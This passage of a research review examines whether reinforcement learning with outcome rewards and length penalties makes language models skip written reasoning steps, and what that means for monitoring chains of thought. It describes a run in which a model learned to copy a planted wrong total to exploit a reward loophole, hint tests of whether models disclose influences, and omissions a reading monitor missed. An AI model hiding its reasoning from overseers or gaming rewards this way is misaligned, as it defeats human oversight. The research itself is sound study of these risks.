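| AIME 2024 | 12,104 | 6,752 | 32.5%, 30.0% |
| Science and engineering questions | 2,597 | 821 | 40.6%, 53.1% |

Accuracy fell slightly on the mathematics tests and rose on the science questions. The researchers chose which version of the model to report based on short responses and reasonable accuracy, so the table shows roughly how much responses could be shortened, not where training would end. GRPO training on the same eight problems also shortened responses at first, but both length and accuracy fluctuated in the second half of training.

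It is hard to tell how much of this shortening came from the algorithm. Before training, the model's right answers on MATH-500 averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong ones 11,519. Part of this gap exists because harder problems need longer solutions. But if longer responses to the *same* problem are also wrong more often, the reward itself favours short ones, and any algorithm that optimises the reward would shorten the model's responses.

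The reward could also penalise long responses indirectly. Responses were limited to 20,000 tokens, and a response without a boxed final answer scored −1, compared with −0.5 for a wrong answer in a box. A response that reached the limit before giving an answer therefore got the lowest score. Running PPO without the division by length would have helped to separate these causes, but Fatemi and colleagues did not do this.

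Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025), in *Shorter but not Worse*, changed the mix of training problems instead. Developers often remove easy problems because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that are all correct. Bounhar and colleagues removed only the problems that their 4-billion-parameter model solved in all 16 attempts, and kept a large share of moderately easy ones. They reasoned that the model would regularly be rewarded for short solutions to these problems and would carry the habit over to harder ones. They trained it using GRPO with a reward based only on correctness, then ran a second stage on harder problems.

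| Test | Average tokens: before, after stage 1, after stage 2 | Accuracy: before, after stage 1, after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-Plus (grade-school problems) | 1,792; 2,124; 1,893 | 89.1%, 89.2%, 89.0% |
| MATH-500 | 5,466; 3,575; 3,162 | 97.6%, 95.0%, 95.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 21,090; 10,604; 9,368 | 73.3%, 60.0%, 70.0% |
| Average of six tests | 11,491; 6,270; 5,712 | 61.7%, 63.9%, 68.6% |

Responses became much shorter on hard problems but slightly longer on grade-school problems. The grade-school problems are the closest to the simple tasks in question, and the ones where a model could most easily do without written steps.

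Bounhar and colleagues did not train a comparison model without the easy problems, so the table can't show that those problems caused the change. A response limit of about 16,000 tokens may have caused much of it. At the start of training, more than 15% of responses reached that limit, and a response cut off before its answer gets no reward. The model's usual AIME solution was longer than the limit. The researchers say they have no theoretical explanation for the shortening.

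Other work suggests that a token limit can have a large effect. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model had to solve several problems within one fixed token budget. During training, its average reward rose from 0.142 to 0.509 and its joint responses became 27% shorter. There was no penalty for long responses, but tokens spent on one problem were not available for the others.

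Shorter responses can also come from unstable training. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) first trained a small model with many updates on each batch of responses. Responses became shorter, but scores on two mathematics tests also fell. With only one update per batch, responses grew longer and scores stayed stable. A fall in length is therefore evidence of skipped steps only if the answers stay correct.

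### Shorter text and skipped steps

These length measurements don't show which text disappeared. A solution cut from 4,842 tokens to 1,965 can still include a lot of working, since the full working for 41 × 31 takes only a few dozen tokens.

Much of what models write is repetition. In an example from *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a model trained with GRPO reduces an angle of 2,250 degrees. It correctly calculates that this is six full turns plus 90 degrees, but then derives this again, expresses doubt about it, and switches between equivalent ways of writing it. Removing the repetition would shorten the response without removing any necessary steps.

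*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a similar pattern early in training. Responses from two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, became shorter during training. The researchers read some of the early responses and found long, sometimes repetitive reasoning, as well as responses that ran out of tokens before reaching an answer.

Steps are easier to count if a model has to write them in a fixed form. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026), models write a small program as a graph whose nodes are operations. After GRPO, the graphs were more compact and the answers more accurate. The paper's explanation is that rewarding right answers discourages unnecessary nodes. But the reward alone would remove an unnecessary node only if that node sometimes led to mistakes. And because the paper measures the change in tokens, it is unclear whether the models dropped useless operations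 or merged useful ones.

*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about sound recordings. With ordinary GRPO, the average response shrank to almost nothing, and the model stopped writing out intermediate reasoning. The same algorithm made correct answers slightly longer on Countdown, so GRPO alone can't account for the collapse. A likely reason is that writing out steps helped the model much less with recordings than it does with Countdown, which requires a search through possible sums.

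## Which tasks and starting models leave room for skipping

A model can skip a step and still answer correctly only if it can do that step internally or already knows the result. So one model may be able to skip steps on a task where another can't. For example, Bai and colleagues studied two small networks, and only the one that had first learned to write out its multiplications could skip the steps and still answer correctly.

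### Accuracy rises and then falls with the number of steps

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, measured how many steps a model should write to be right most often. They built a task in which they could choose the size of each step. A problem is a sum with T additions, and each line of the solution carries out t of them, so a solution has about N = T/t lines. The sum 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 has six additions. With one addition per line, the solution starts with 1 + 2 = 3 and 3 + 3 = 6 and reaches 21 + 7 = 28 on the sixth line. With three per line, it has only two lines, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 and 10 + 5 + 6 + 7 = 28. (The real problems also have brackets that fix the order, and they keep only the last digit of each result.)

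The two-line solution merges steps, and every solution in the training data was valid. The experiment can therefore show when merging steps helps, but not whether a model would fake them.

The researchers trained small networks of five to nine layers on problems with 12 to 80 additions, with 1 to 12 additions on each line of the solution. A control token after the question set the number of additions per line. At test time, they could choose this token to compare long and short solutions to problems of the same size.

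Accuracy first rose with the number of lines in the solution and then fell. The number of lines that gave the highest accuracy was larger for longer sums and smaller for deeper networks. For longer sums, accuracy was also highest with more additions per line.

Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary language models. They had Qwen2.5 models write 60 solutions per problem for a set of hard MATH problems, using worked examples in the prompt to vary how detailed the solutions were. Accuracy peaked at 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and at 4 steps for the 72-billion-parameter model. These figures are rough, because the researchers counted lines of text as steps, grouped the counts into wide bins and used only 30 problems per model. Problems that were harder for a given model tended to need more steps, with a correlation of 0.57 for the smallest model and between 0.30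 and 0.47 for four others.

The results for ordinary models are weaker evidence than those from the addition task. An ordinary model may write more lines when it has trouble with a problem, and the extra length would then result from that trouble rather than cause the errors. The control token rules this out in the addition task.

### Why both very short and very long solutions fail

Wu and colleagues explain the peak with a simple model of how errors accumulate. On every line, a model has to do two things. It has to set up the next sub-problem, which means picking out the right numbers, and it has to compute the result. Let σ be the chance of an error in the first and E the chance of an error in the second. The accuracy of a solution with N lines is then

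A(N) = α × [(1 − σ)(1 − E)]^N

where α doesn't depend on N. Writing more lines makes each computation smaller, so E falls. But every additional line is another chance to go wrong.

In the simplest version, σ = T/C and E = T/(NM). C stands for the longest problem that the model's training prepared it for, and M for the number of additions it can handle in one line. The accuracy is then highest at

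N* = T/(Mx)

where x is the value of E at the peak, which depends only on T/C. (Wu and colleagues write the same result in a different form.) Doubling M halves the best number of lines.

The networks' training losses give some support for treating the two errors differently. The loss on the results of the computations was about 10,000 times as high for lines with 12 additions as for lines with one. The loss on setting up the sub-problem differed only by a factor of about three, and deeper networks did no better at this than shallow ones. So a stronger model gets better at computing a big step, but its error in setting up each line stays about the same.

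These figures are invented to show what this implies. Three models solve a sum with 24 additions, and each has a 1% chance of setting up a line wrongly. The weakest model miscalculates a line 0.1% of the time when the line has one addition, 0.2% with three, 1% with six, 15% with 12 and 60% with 24. At the same error rate, the middle model can handle twice as many additions per line as the weakest, and the strongest can handle eight times as many. No model miscalculates a line less than 0.1% of the time.

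| Additions per line | Lines | Weakest model | Middle model | Strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| 3 | 8 | 91% | 92% | 92% |
| 6 | 4 | 92% | 95% | 96% |
| 12 | 2 | 71% | 96% | 98% |
| 24 | 1 | 40% | 84% | 99% |

The best number of solution lines is four for the weakest model, two for the middle one and one (just the answer) for the strongest. Every intermediate result therefore slightly lowers the strongest model's chance of a right answer, so an outcome reward would favour leaving them all out.

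The formula probably overstates the harm of writing out steps, because it treats every error as final. Real models sometimes correct mistakes in their written steps, which they can't do if they skip the steps. Wu and colleagues don't model checking separately and treat it as another way to divide up a problem.

### What reinforcement learning did to the length

Wu and colleagues then applied PPO with an outcome reward to a network that had learned from an equal mix of solution lengths. All the problems had 24 additions, and the network's accuracy depended on the length of the solution:

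| Lines in the solution | 5 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96% | 95% | 94% | 89% | 68% |

Over 40 training steps, the network increasingly chose five-line solutions. If it initially used each of the five solution lengths equally often, its average accuracy was about 88%. Five-line solutions were 8 points above that average, and 24-line solutions, which have one addition per line, were 20 points below it. At first, the reward therefore mainly discouraged 24-line solutions.

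It is less clear why training favoured five-line solutions over six-line ones, since their accuracy differed by only one point. PPO itself can favour shorter correct answers, as Fatemi and colleagues argued, and this experiment doesn't separate that effect from the reward's. Five lines is also the shortest length in the plot, so the run can't show whether the network would have moved to even shorter solutions.

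Wu and colleagues also analyze a simplified case in which a model chooses only the number of lines, N, and is rewarded with probability A(N). They prove that gradient ascent on the expected reward leads the model to the most accurate length. If two lengths are equally accurate, the reward favors neither.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model showed a similar change during GRPO training on programming problems. Its average response became shorter as its accuracy rose. But an average over right and wrong responses can't show which steps disappeared, or whether the model merged them.

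Wu and colleagues called this a "simplicity bias" in the 2025 version of the paper. In the abstract of the version published in 2026, they instead describe reinforcement learning as calibrating the length of the chain. The second description fits the theory better, because a model should learn to write fewer lines if it starts with too many and more if it starts with too few.

### A task that no model can always solve at once

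On some tasks, even a very strong model can't skip all the steps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander et al., 2026) studies one such task. The model sees the links of two separate chains in scrambled order, and a starting point on one of the chains. It has to name the last point of that chain. For example, if the chains are A→B→C→D and P→Q→R→S and the starting point is B, a model that writes its steps can write C and then D. The attempt ends when the model writes either end point, here D or S, and the model earns a reward of 1 if it has written the right one.

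A guess between the two end points is right half the time. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that once the chains are long enough, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do the task reliably, either in a single step or with any fixed number of written steps. The proof relies on a widely believed but unproved conjecture about which problems shallow circuits can solve. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, writing steps is a necessity on this task, not just a propensity.

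The reward depends only on the final answer, so a model could move back and forth along the right chain for thousands of steps and still be rewarded for finishing at the right end. Ran-Milo and colleagues nevertheless prove that this training can teach a simplified one-layer network to go straight to the end, one link at a time. Before training, the network must already move forwards slightly more often than backwards, and the training problems must include enough easy ones that start only a few links from the end.

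If both conditions hold, the training time needed grows roughly with the square of the chain's length, and the network can then solve problems longer than any it trained on. If every training problem instead starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, training changes almost nothing for a time that grows exponentially with that length.

The easy problems are necessary because an untrained network sometimes jumps to a distant point, often on the other chain. After such a jump, it is equally likely to finish at either end. If h is the chance of at least one jump, and S is the chance of a right answer when there is none, then

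chance of a right answer = (1 − h) × S + h × ½

Suppose one move in ten is a jump. If the network starts two links from the end, it can get there without a jump at most 81% of the time (0.9²), so its accuracy could be as high as about 90%. It gets more reward the better it moves between jumps. If it starts 50 links away, it can avoid a jump at most 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). Its accuracy then can't be higher than about 50.3%, however well it moves between jumps, so the reward hardly distinguishes good moves from bad ones.

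This probably also explains why training favors straight walks over wandering ones, since a longer walk has more chances to go wrong. Wu and colleagues' long solutions also have more chances to go wrong.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested how much easy problems matter using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Each problem was a set of equations that defined some variables in terms of others, and the model had to find the value of one variable. The researchers graded the problems by how much reasoning they required, and rewarded only the final answer and its format.

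| Training problems | Accuracy on problems at level 15 |
|---|---|
| Level 15 only | 52.9% |
| Levels 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Levels 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

Training on the hard problems alone worked much less well, even though those were the problems on the test, but it didn't fail as completely as it does in the theorem. Training on very easy problems alone didn't work.

The model's solutions are also some evidence against skipping. In a version of the task where the variables formed a single chain, a language model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions from the trained model as tracing the chain back to a known value and then computing each variable in turn. Language models can be poor judges of reasoning, as Taşaltı and colleagues showed, but solutions that follow the whole chain in order are fairly easy to recognise.

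### A task that models could solve at once but don't learn to

A model may also need written steps because it hasn't learned to do without them, even if its network is large enough. In Tsilivis and colleagues' parity experiment, described earlier, for example, transformers had to tell whether the number of 1s in a string was odd or even. A shallow transformer can in principle compute this without writing anything, but learning to do so from questions and answers alone is believed to take an enormous number of examples. Learning is quick when the examples include written running results.

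Before reinforcement learning, the model therefore wrote out its steps a quarter of the time and otherwise guessed, with a 50% chance of being right. After training, it usually wrote out its steps.

The process is easiest to follow with the simplest of the training methods that the researchers tried, which keeps only the rewarded responses and trains the model to imitate them. If p is the share of responses with written steps, their share among the rewarded responses is

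p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p)

The model learns to write out its steps this often, and the next round begins. Each round doubles the ratio of responses with written steps to guesses, so the share with written steps rises from 25% to 40%, 57%, 73%, 84% and 91%. Even a model that began by writing out its steps in only one of every thousand responses would do so in about half of them after ten rounds.

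Tsilivis and colleagues prove that this happens in a simplified linear model. The reward in their proof also requires any written steps to be correct, but in their experiments GRPO had the same effect with a reward for the final answer alone.

The change can look more sudden than it is. Researchers often test a model with *greedy decoding*, in which it always writes its most likely next token. In the parity task, a response with written steps always begins with the first digit, and so do half the guesses. If p is the probability of a response with written steps, the model continues after that digit with probability 2p/(1 + p), which is above one half when p is above one third. Under greedy decoding, a model with p at 25% never writes out its steps, but after a single round, with p at 40%, it always does. If written steps were slowly becoming rarer, greedy decoding would likewise show them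 disappearing all at once.

Tsilivis and colleagues got similar results on harder tasks. They trained small transformers on five-digit multiplication, with the working included in a quarter of the examples. Reinforcement learning could then raise the models' accuracy from about 0% to 100%. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on grade-school problems, only 5% of which came with a chain of thought. With GRPO, it soon matched a model trained on full solutions, and its responses became longer. Its responses then continued to improve and lengthen, becoming more accurate and longer than the comparison model's. The doubling of the odds can't explain this later phase, and the researchers suspect that the model is drawing on its pretraining.

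### If short answers already succeed

Bare answers do badly on both the chain task and the parity task, but they may do well on simple arithmetic. The parity calculation extends easily to that case. If a response with written steps is right with probability a and a bare answer is right with probability c, each round multiplies the odds that the model writes its steps by a/c. The table assumes that the model initially writes its steps in 25% of responses.

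| Right with steps (a) | Right without steps (c) | Odds multiplied each round by | Effect on the share with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 2 | Reaches 90% after 5 rounds |
| 100% | 95% | 1.05 | Reaches 90% after 65 rounds |
| 95% | 95% | 1 | Stays at 25% |
| 95% | 99% | 0.96 | Falls to 10% after 27 rounds |

The mechanism that lengthened responses in the parity experiment would therefore not change their length if bare answers were as accurate as answers with reasoning, and would shorten them if bare answers were more accurate. Wu and colleagues' theory predicts the same. Any change on an easy task would also be slow, because the differences in accuracy are small.

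Ran-Milo and colleagues' theorem is about a one-layer network, which learns from the easy problems in its training data to go link by link because it has no shorter way to reach the end. The theorem doesn't cover deeper networks, which might be able to follow several links internally. If a deeper network could do this reliably, writing fewer points would give it fewer chances to make a mistake, and the reward would probably favour larger steps. The network would then learn from easy problems to skip points, at least when the end is near.

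All of this applies only if the starting model sometimes skips steps and sometimes writes them out, because training multiplies the odds of skipping, and odds of zero stay at zero. This is one reason the same reward had different effects on different starting models, both in Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiments with different pretraining and in Yu and colleagues' experiments with worked examples.

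### A run in which the answer came first

A small arithmetic experiment from 2026 shows that the wording of the prompt can also affect whether a model learns to skip steps. A researcher used GRPO to train the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to evaluate expressions such as 19 + 10 + 2 from left to right. The prompt described the task but gave no examples, and the model tended to write the answer first and explain it afterwards. One response answered 41, then gave an explanation that began with 19 + 10 = 29 and ended in 31. During training, the model stopped writing the explanations and gave only its guess.

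The explanation that reinforcement learning removed here was not reasoning, because it came after the answer and couldn't affect it. By the definition used here, it isn't part of the chain of thought. The model also became less accurate, with its score falling from 0.31 to 0.16. Shortcut reasoning requires right answers, and training that is working properly should not halve the score, so something else was probably wrong with the run.

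The explanations had no effect on the score, so the reward did nothing to protect them, but it also can't explain why they disappeared.

The researcher then added a few worked examples to the prompt, each with the reasoning before the answer. Largely because of these examples, the small model went from getting most problems wrong to solving nearly every problem before training began, so GRPO had almost nothing to learn from. Training worked as intended only with harder expressions, where the accuracy of the model's sampled responses rose from 0.50 to 0.89.

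In another run, the researcher deliberately let a short answer earn the reward by having the checking program also accept the total that results from ignoring all the minus signs. The model never found this loophole on its own. The researcher then printed the wrong total in the prompt as the result of a previous attempt, added an example that copied it, and made the expressions longer. Within about five training steps, the model had stopped doing arithmetic and was copying the number every time. Its answers were wrong, so this isn't shortcut reasoning either, but it shows how quickly GRPO can remove written steps when the model has begun to write short responses and they earn the reward more reliably.

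These were single runs with one very small model, and they can't show how common either outcome is.

### How the boundary has moved

Nearly all experiments on reinforcement learning and skipping use models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. The leading models can do much more without writing out their reasoning. In tests reported by 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved 40-minute competition problems this way.

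The time a student needs doesn't measure how many steps the model carried out, and the model may have used a different method. Still, such problems are far harder than anything that counts as a simple task here.

In May 2026, AISI warned that overseeing AI systems was likely to become harder. That December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The evidence comes from AISI's pre-release tests of models.

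OpenAI's researchers linked reasoning without a chain of thought to better text prediction, which they measured by *perplexity*. Perplexity is lower when a model is less uncertain about the next token in a text. The researchers treat this kind of reasoning as only an imperfect indicator of how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through the chain of thought to become harder as models become more intelligent.

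In the forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and asks all the leading developers to publish such figures for their own models. If the link holds, developers can hardly avoid this effect, because the aim of pretraining is to predict text better.

The network's design also affects how much room a model has to skip written steps. The post cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a *looped transformer*, which passes its internal results through the same layers several times before it writes a token. This lets a model carry out a longer series of dependent steps without writing them down. Wu and colleagues suggested looped transformers in 2025 as a way to give harder steps more computation.

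A fixed number of loops raises the limit that Ran-Milo and colleagues proved but doesn't remove it. A network that runs 20 layers five times is no deeper than one with 100 layers, so it still can't compute a long enough chain of steps. A two-digit product is well below the limit even without looping.

The starting model has changed, but none of this shows that rewarding final answers made models better at reasoning silently. A small model may need to write 1230 + 41 to reliably get 1271 for 41 × 31, in which case an outcome reward favors keeping the step. A leading model can almost certainly do this multiplication without writing anything, like the strongest model in the table of invented figures. On problems this easy, rewarding the answer does little to preserve the working and perhaps slightly favors dropping it. Even a small reward for using fewer tokens could then be enough to make the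 model skip the working.

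## What happens when brevity is rewarded

Longer responses cost developers more money and keep users waiting, so developers have a reason to reward brevity as well as correctness. Asking for brevity in the prompt doesn't always work. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. It used about 3,400 tokens on average when told to solve competition problems in fewer than 256, and about 3,800 when allowed 4,096, so the limit had little effect.

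They changed the reward instead, adding a *length penalty* that lowers the score of longer responses. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did something similar when it trained its model Kimi k1.5.

### A penalty that applies only to right answers

Arora and Zanette's reward for a response is

R = accuracy × (1 − α·σ(z)), where z = (length − mean length) / standard deviation of length

Accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean and standard deviation come from the correct responses to the same prompt, so z measures a response's length relative to theirs. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps z to between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If α is below 1, even a very long right answer scores higher than a wrong one.

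Suppose a model answers 41 × 31 eight times and is always right. Four responses are bare answers of 5 tokens, and four are full workings of 45 tokens. The mean length is 25 and the standard deviation is 20, so z is −1 for the bare answers and +1 for the full workings. With α = 0.4, the rewards are

bare answer: 1 − 0.4 × 0.27 = 0.89

full working: 1 − 0.4 × 0.73 = 0.71

An outcome reward alone would produce no update from this group. Arora and Zanette compare each response's score with the average of the other seven. With the length penalty, each bare answer scores about 0.11 above that baseline, and each full working scores about 0.11 below it. On very easy questions, then, the model may learn almost entirely from differences in length.

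The rewards would be the same if the full workings had 7 tokens instead of 45, because z depends on relative length. The pressure to shorten responses therefore doesn't weaken as they get shorter, as long as some right answers are still shorter than others.

The penalty can favour short responses even when they are less accurate than long ones. The table below extends the example to other values of α, assuming that short and long responses make up equal shares of the right answers. The last column gives the accuracy at which short responses receive the same average reward as long ones that are right 95% of the time.

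| α | Reward for a short right answer | Reward for a long right answer | Accuracy that short responses need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 86% |
| 0.4 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 75% |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 35% |

Arora and Zanette tested length penalties up to α = 0.4, and Nohara and colleagues later tried values up to 1.0. Under such a penalty, a reasoning step increases the reward only if it improves accuracy enough to outweigh the penalty for its tokens.

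Arora and Zanette prove that, in an idealised setting, the model that maximises this reward always gives the shortest correct response. For 41 × 31, that is the bare answer. The proof assumes that a model can learn to give any response with any probability, so it doesn't cover models that need the working to find the answer.

A simpler penalty subtracts a fixed amount for every token, so a 5,000-token solution loses ten times as much as a 500-token one, even if it solves a harder problem that needs the extra length. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) identifies a mismatch between difficulty and penalty as one reason simple length penalties often lower performance. Arora and Zanette compare each response only with others to the same question, which should reduce this problem.

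### How much text disappears

Arora and Zanette trained two models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, for 100 steps on 3,200 mathematics problems. These are the results for the larger one:

| Test | Average tokens: before, α = 0.1, α = 0.4 | Accuracy: before, α = 0.1, α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 1,547; 528; 133 | 92.0%, 90.3%, 83.6% |
| MATH-500 | 4,086; 2,568; 1,678 | 93.2%, 91.0%, 84.4% |
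| AIME 2024 | 12,837; 10,802; 8,798 | 56.3%, 53.0%, 49.9% |

The penalty didn't cause all of the shortening. Responses also became somewhat shorter without it (α = 0), which Arora and Zanette attribute to the division by response length.

With α = 0.4, responses used 91% fewer tokens on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and 31% fewer on AIME problems. One likely reason is that the starting model's responses to easy problems varied more in length. Its shortest response to a GSM8K problem was typically 44% shorter than its average response to that problem, compared with 26% for AIME, so training had relatively shorter solutions to reinforce on easy problems.

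Much of the text that training removed was padding. When asked for 1 + 1, the starting model wrote more than a page about apples, Roman numerals and the axioms of arithmetic. After training with α = 0.4, it named the two numbers, added them and gave the answer, with some repetition but no missing steps.

The model also checked its work less. On MATH-500, words such as "verify" and "check" fell 74%, from 4.6 per response to 1.2, and words that signal a change of mind, such as "wait", fell 67%, from 19.1 to 6.4. Both drops were slightly larger than the 59% drop in length. A chain of reasoning can be complete and valid without a check, but the model has fewer chances to catch a mistake.

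The strongest penalty probably also removed some useful text, because the error rate on grade-school problems doubled from 8% to 16%. By the calculation above, the reward at α = 0.4 can favour short responses even when their accuracy is 20 percentage points lower.

Training the model to imitate only its shortest correct answers worked less well. On MATH-500, it averaged 1,407 tokens and 78.2% accuracy, compared with 1,678 tokens and 84.4% for reinforcement learning with the strongest penalty. The comparison isn't exact because the lengths differ a little, but the explanation Abdulsalam and colleagues gave for rejection fine-tuning, which discards failures, may also apply here.

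A length penalty can remove nearly all the written reasoning if the task doesn't require it. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to judge whether a story contains a plot hole. Without a penalty, the model averaged 115 tokens and 88.7% accuracy. With a penalty on responses over a set length, it averaged 17 tokens and 91.9%. Seventeen tokens leave room for about one sentence, so most of its right answers must have come with little or no written argument. This is good evidence that rewarding brevity can shorten responses this much without reducing accuracy, although a yes-or-no judgment about a story is a different kind of task from arithmetic.

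### When accuracy collapses

In *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, Dai, Liu and Si (2025) trained Qwen3-8B using GRPO with the same form of penalty and α = 0.2. Accuracy held at first, then began to fall after about 40 training steps. The table also includes their remedy, GRPO-λ.

| Model | GSM8K: tokens, accuracy | AIME 2024: tokens, accuracy | Average accuracy on five tests |
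|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2,370; 95.4% | 15,326; 74.1% | 81.9% |
| Constant penalty, stopped earlier | 1,323; 95.4% | 9,266; 71.9% | 81.9% |
| Constant penalty, full run | 250; 94.6% | 2,037; 32.1% | 68.5% |
| GRPO-λ, full run | 1,114; 95.5% | 8,714; 74.4% | 83.4% |

In the full run with a constant penalty, accuracy on AIME fell by more than half. On grade-school problems, the model's responses became 89% shorter, but accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Anyone who tested the model only on easy problems would hardly have noticed the loss in accuracy.

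The collapse was much worse than anything in Arora and Zanette's results, even though α was only half their highest value. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards may be part of the reason. In the example with eight right answers to 41 × 31, the division turns the advantages into +1 and −1, and it would do the same with α = 0.001. When all the answers are right, the rewards differ only because of length, and the division scales those differences to the same size however small α is. Arora and Zanette identified this problem and left the division out. When they put it back in with α = 0.05, responses rapidly became shorter and accuracy dropped sharply. Dai and colleagues kept the division, but they also used a different model and four times as many questions per step, so the division may not be the whole explanation.

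Dai and colleagues blame the timing of the length penalty, arguing that a model should learn to solve problems reliably before training rewards it for being brief. Their method, GRPO-λ, ranks the questions in each batch by the share of correct answers and applies the penalty only to the top 20%. The other questions get an ordinary outcome reward. With this change, accuracy stayed stable for at least 100 training steps.

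Others delay the penalty for the whole model. *Shorten After You're Right* (Yuan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) penalizes length only once accuracy during training is improving steadily. Even then, it penalizes only right answers that are longer than the shortest right answer by more than a set margin. On logic puzzles, average response length over the training run was 40% lower, and performance rose by 14 points. On mathematics, length was 33% lower and performance stayed the same.

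*Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) strengthens the length penalty during training while accuracy holds up and weakens it when the shortening goes too far. This cut response length by more than half with similar accuracy and avoided the collapse that occurred with a fixed penalty. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes other methods that apply the penalty only after the model reaches a target accuracy or switch it off when accuracy drops.

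These results all show that it helps to make the penalty depend on accuracy, but they don't show that starting the penalty early causes the collapse. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, the constant penalty first shortened responses by 45% with no loss of average accuracy, and did damage only when it continued. Yuan and colleagues' margin addresses this directly, because a response already close in length to the shortest correct one gains nothing from losing a few more tokens.

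These safeguards protect accuracy rather than written steps. If a model can multiply 41 by 31 without writing anything, skipping the steps doesn't lower its accuracy, so there is no reason to relax the penalty. GRPO-λ even concentrates the penalty on the questions the model answers most reliably. Dai and colleagues also observed that chains of thought quickly became much shorter when the training problems were too easy.

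### Reading by paragraph instead of by word

A model can also keep its accuracy on mathematics but become less thorough at other work. In 2026, two researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 2,400 of the same kind of mathematics problems, using Arora and Zanette's reward and, like them, not dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. Their most compressed model wrote about 15% as much as the original. Accuracy on AIME 2025 held up during training, but the model attempted each problem only once per test, so the researchers could have missed a drop of several points.

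They then gave the model a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelled word, "independant", and asked it to count the spelling errors. The original model went through the text word by word and got the right count in 94% of attempts. After 100 steps of training with α = 0.4, it got the right count in 84%. In half of the wrong responses, the model had considered whole paragraphs at a time and reported no errors.

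When the researchers asked the trained model to think step by step, it went back to checking each word. It could still use this careful method but had become less likely to do so. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, its propensity to write out the work had changed, but the work was still necessary for the task.

The model chooses between words and paragraphs at the start of its chain of thought, so the length penalty affected how it planned its work as well as when it stopped. The penalty can affect early choices because the first token gets the same advantage as the last.

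Each model made 100 attempts, and a gap of 10 points is about 2.3 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. The comparison is also with the model before any reinforcement learning, and training on the same problems without a penalty might have made it less careful too. The responses that missed the error show what can happen when a habit of saving tokens carries over to a task where the model needs them, but they aren't shortcut reasoning, because they were wrong.

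The researchers saw a different kind of omission in a programming task. The model had to move one function out of a larger block of code and return the whole block. After training with the strongest length penalty, it often made the change correctly but stopped before copying out the rest. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later part also needed editing, the model included that part and its performance fully recovered. The penalty counts tokens in the answer as well as in the chain of thought, so leaving out text that only has to be copied reduces the penalty as much as skipping a calculation of the same length. A second language model that read the chains couldn't tell that the first would leave anything out.

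### Whether penalised models admit to using a hint

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties among the reasons to expect chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring. A model trained to use fewer tokens might leave out information an overseer needs. Researchers have examined this with the *hint test* and reached opposite conclusions.

In this test, a model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a planted hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. If the model switches to D, the hint probably influenced it. The score is the share of switched answers for which the chain of thought discloses the hint's influence.

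Arora and Zanette ran the test on 5,000 questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. Their 7-billion-parameter model disclosed the hint in 62% of cases before training. After training, the rate was 58%, 48%, 52% and 52% for α = 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, so it fell at every penalty strength but didn't fall steadily as the penalty increased. A related model that hadn't learned to reason at length disclosed the hint in 30% of cases.

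The researchers who trained Qwen3-4B found that the more a length penalty had shortened a model's responses to mathematics problems, the more often the model disclosed hints on MMLU. This held for Qwen3-4B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, and the models that Arora and Zanette had trained.

| | Arora and Zanette | The Qwen3-4B researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Models | One model with 7 billion parameters | Two models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, plus Arora and Zanette's |
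| Training problems | 3,200 in mathematics | 2,400 from the same collection |
| Hints | A professor's opinion | Several kinds |
| What counts as disclosure | The chain contains a word such as "Stanford" or "professor" | A language model judges that the chain bases the answer on the hint |
| Control for length | None | Compared responses of similar length |
| Disclosure after a length penalty | Fell | Rose |

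The training data was nearly the same, so it can't explain much of the disagreement. The choice of model can't explain it either, because the second group got the opposite result using the first group's models. When the second group instead counted any mention of the hint and placed the hint where it gave similar figures, they reproduced Arora and Zanette's results within the margin of error for all but one model.

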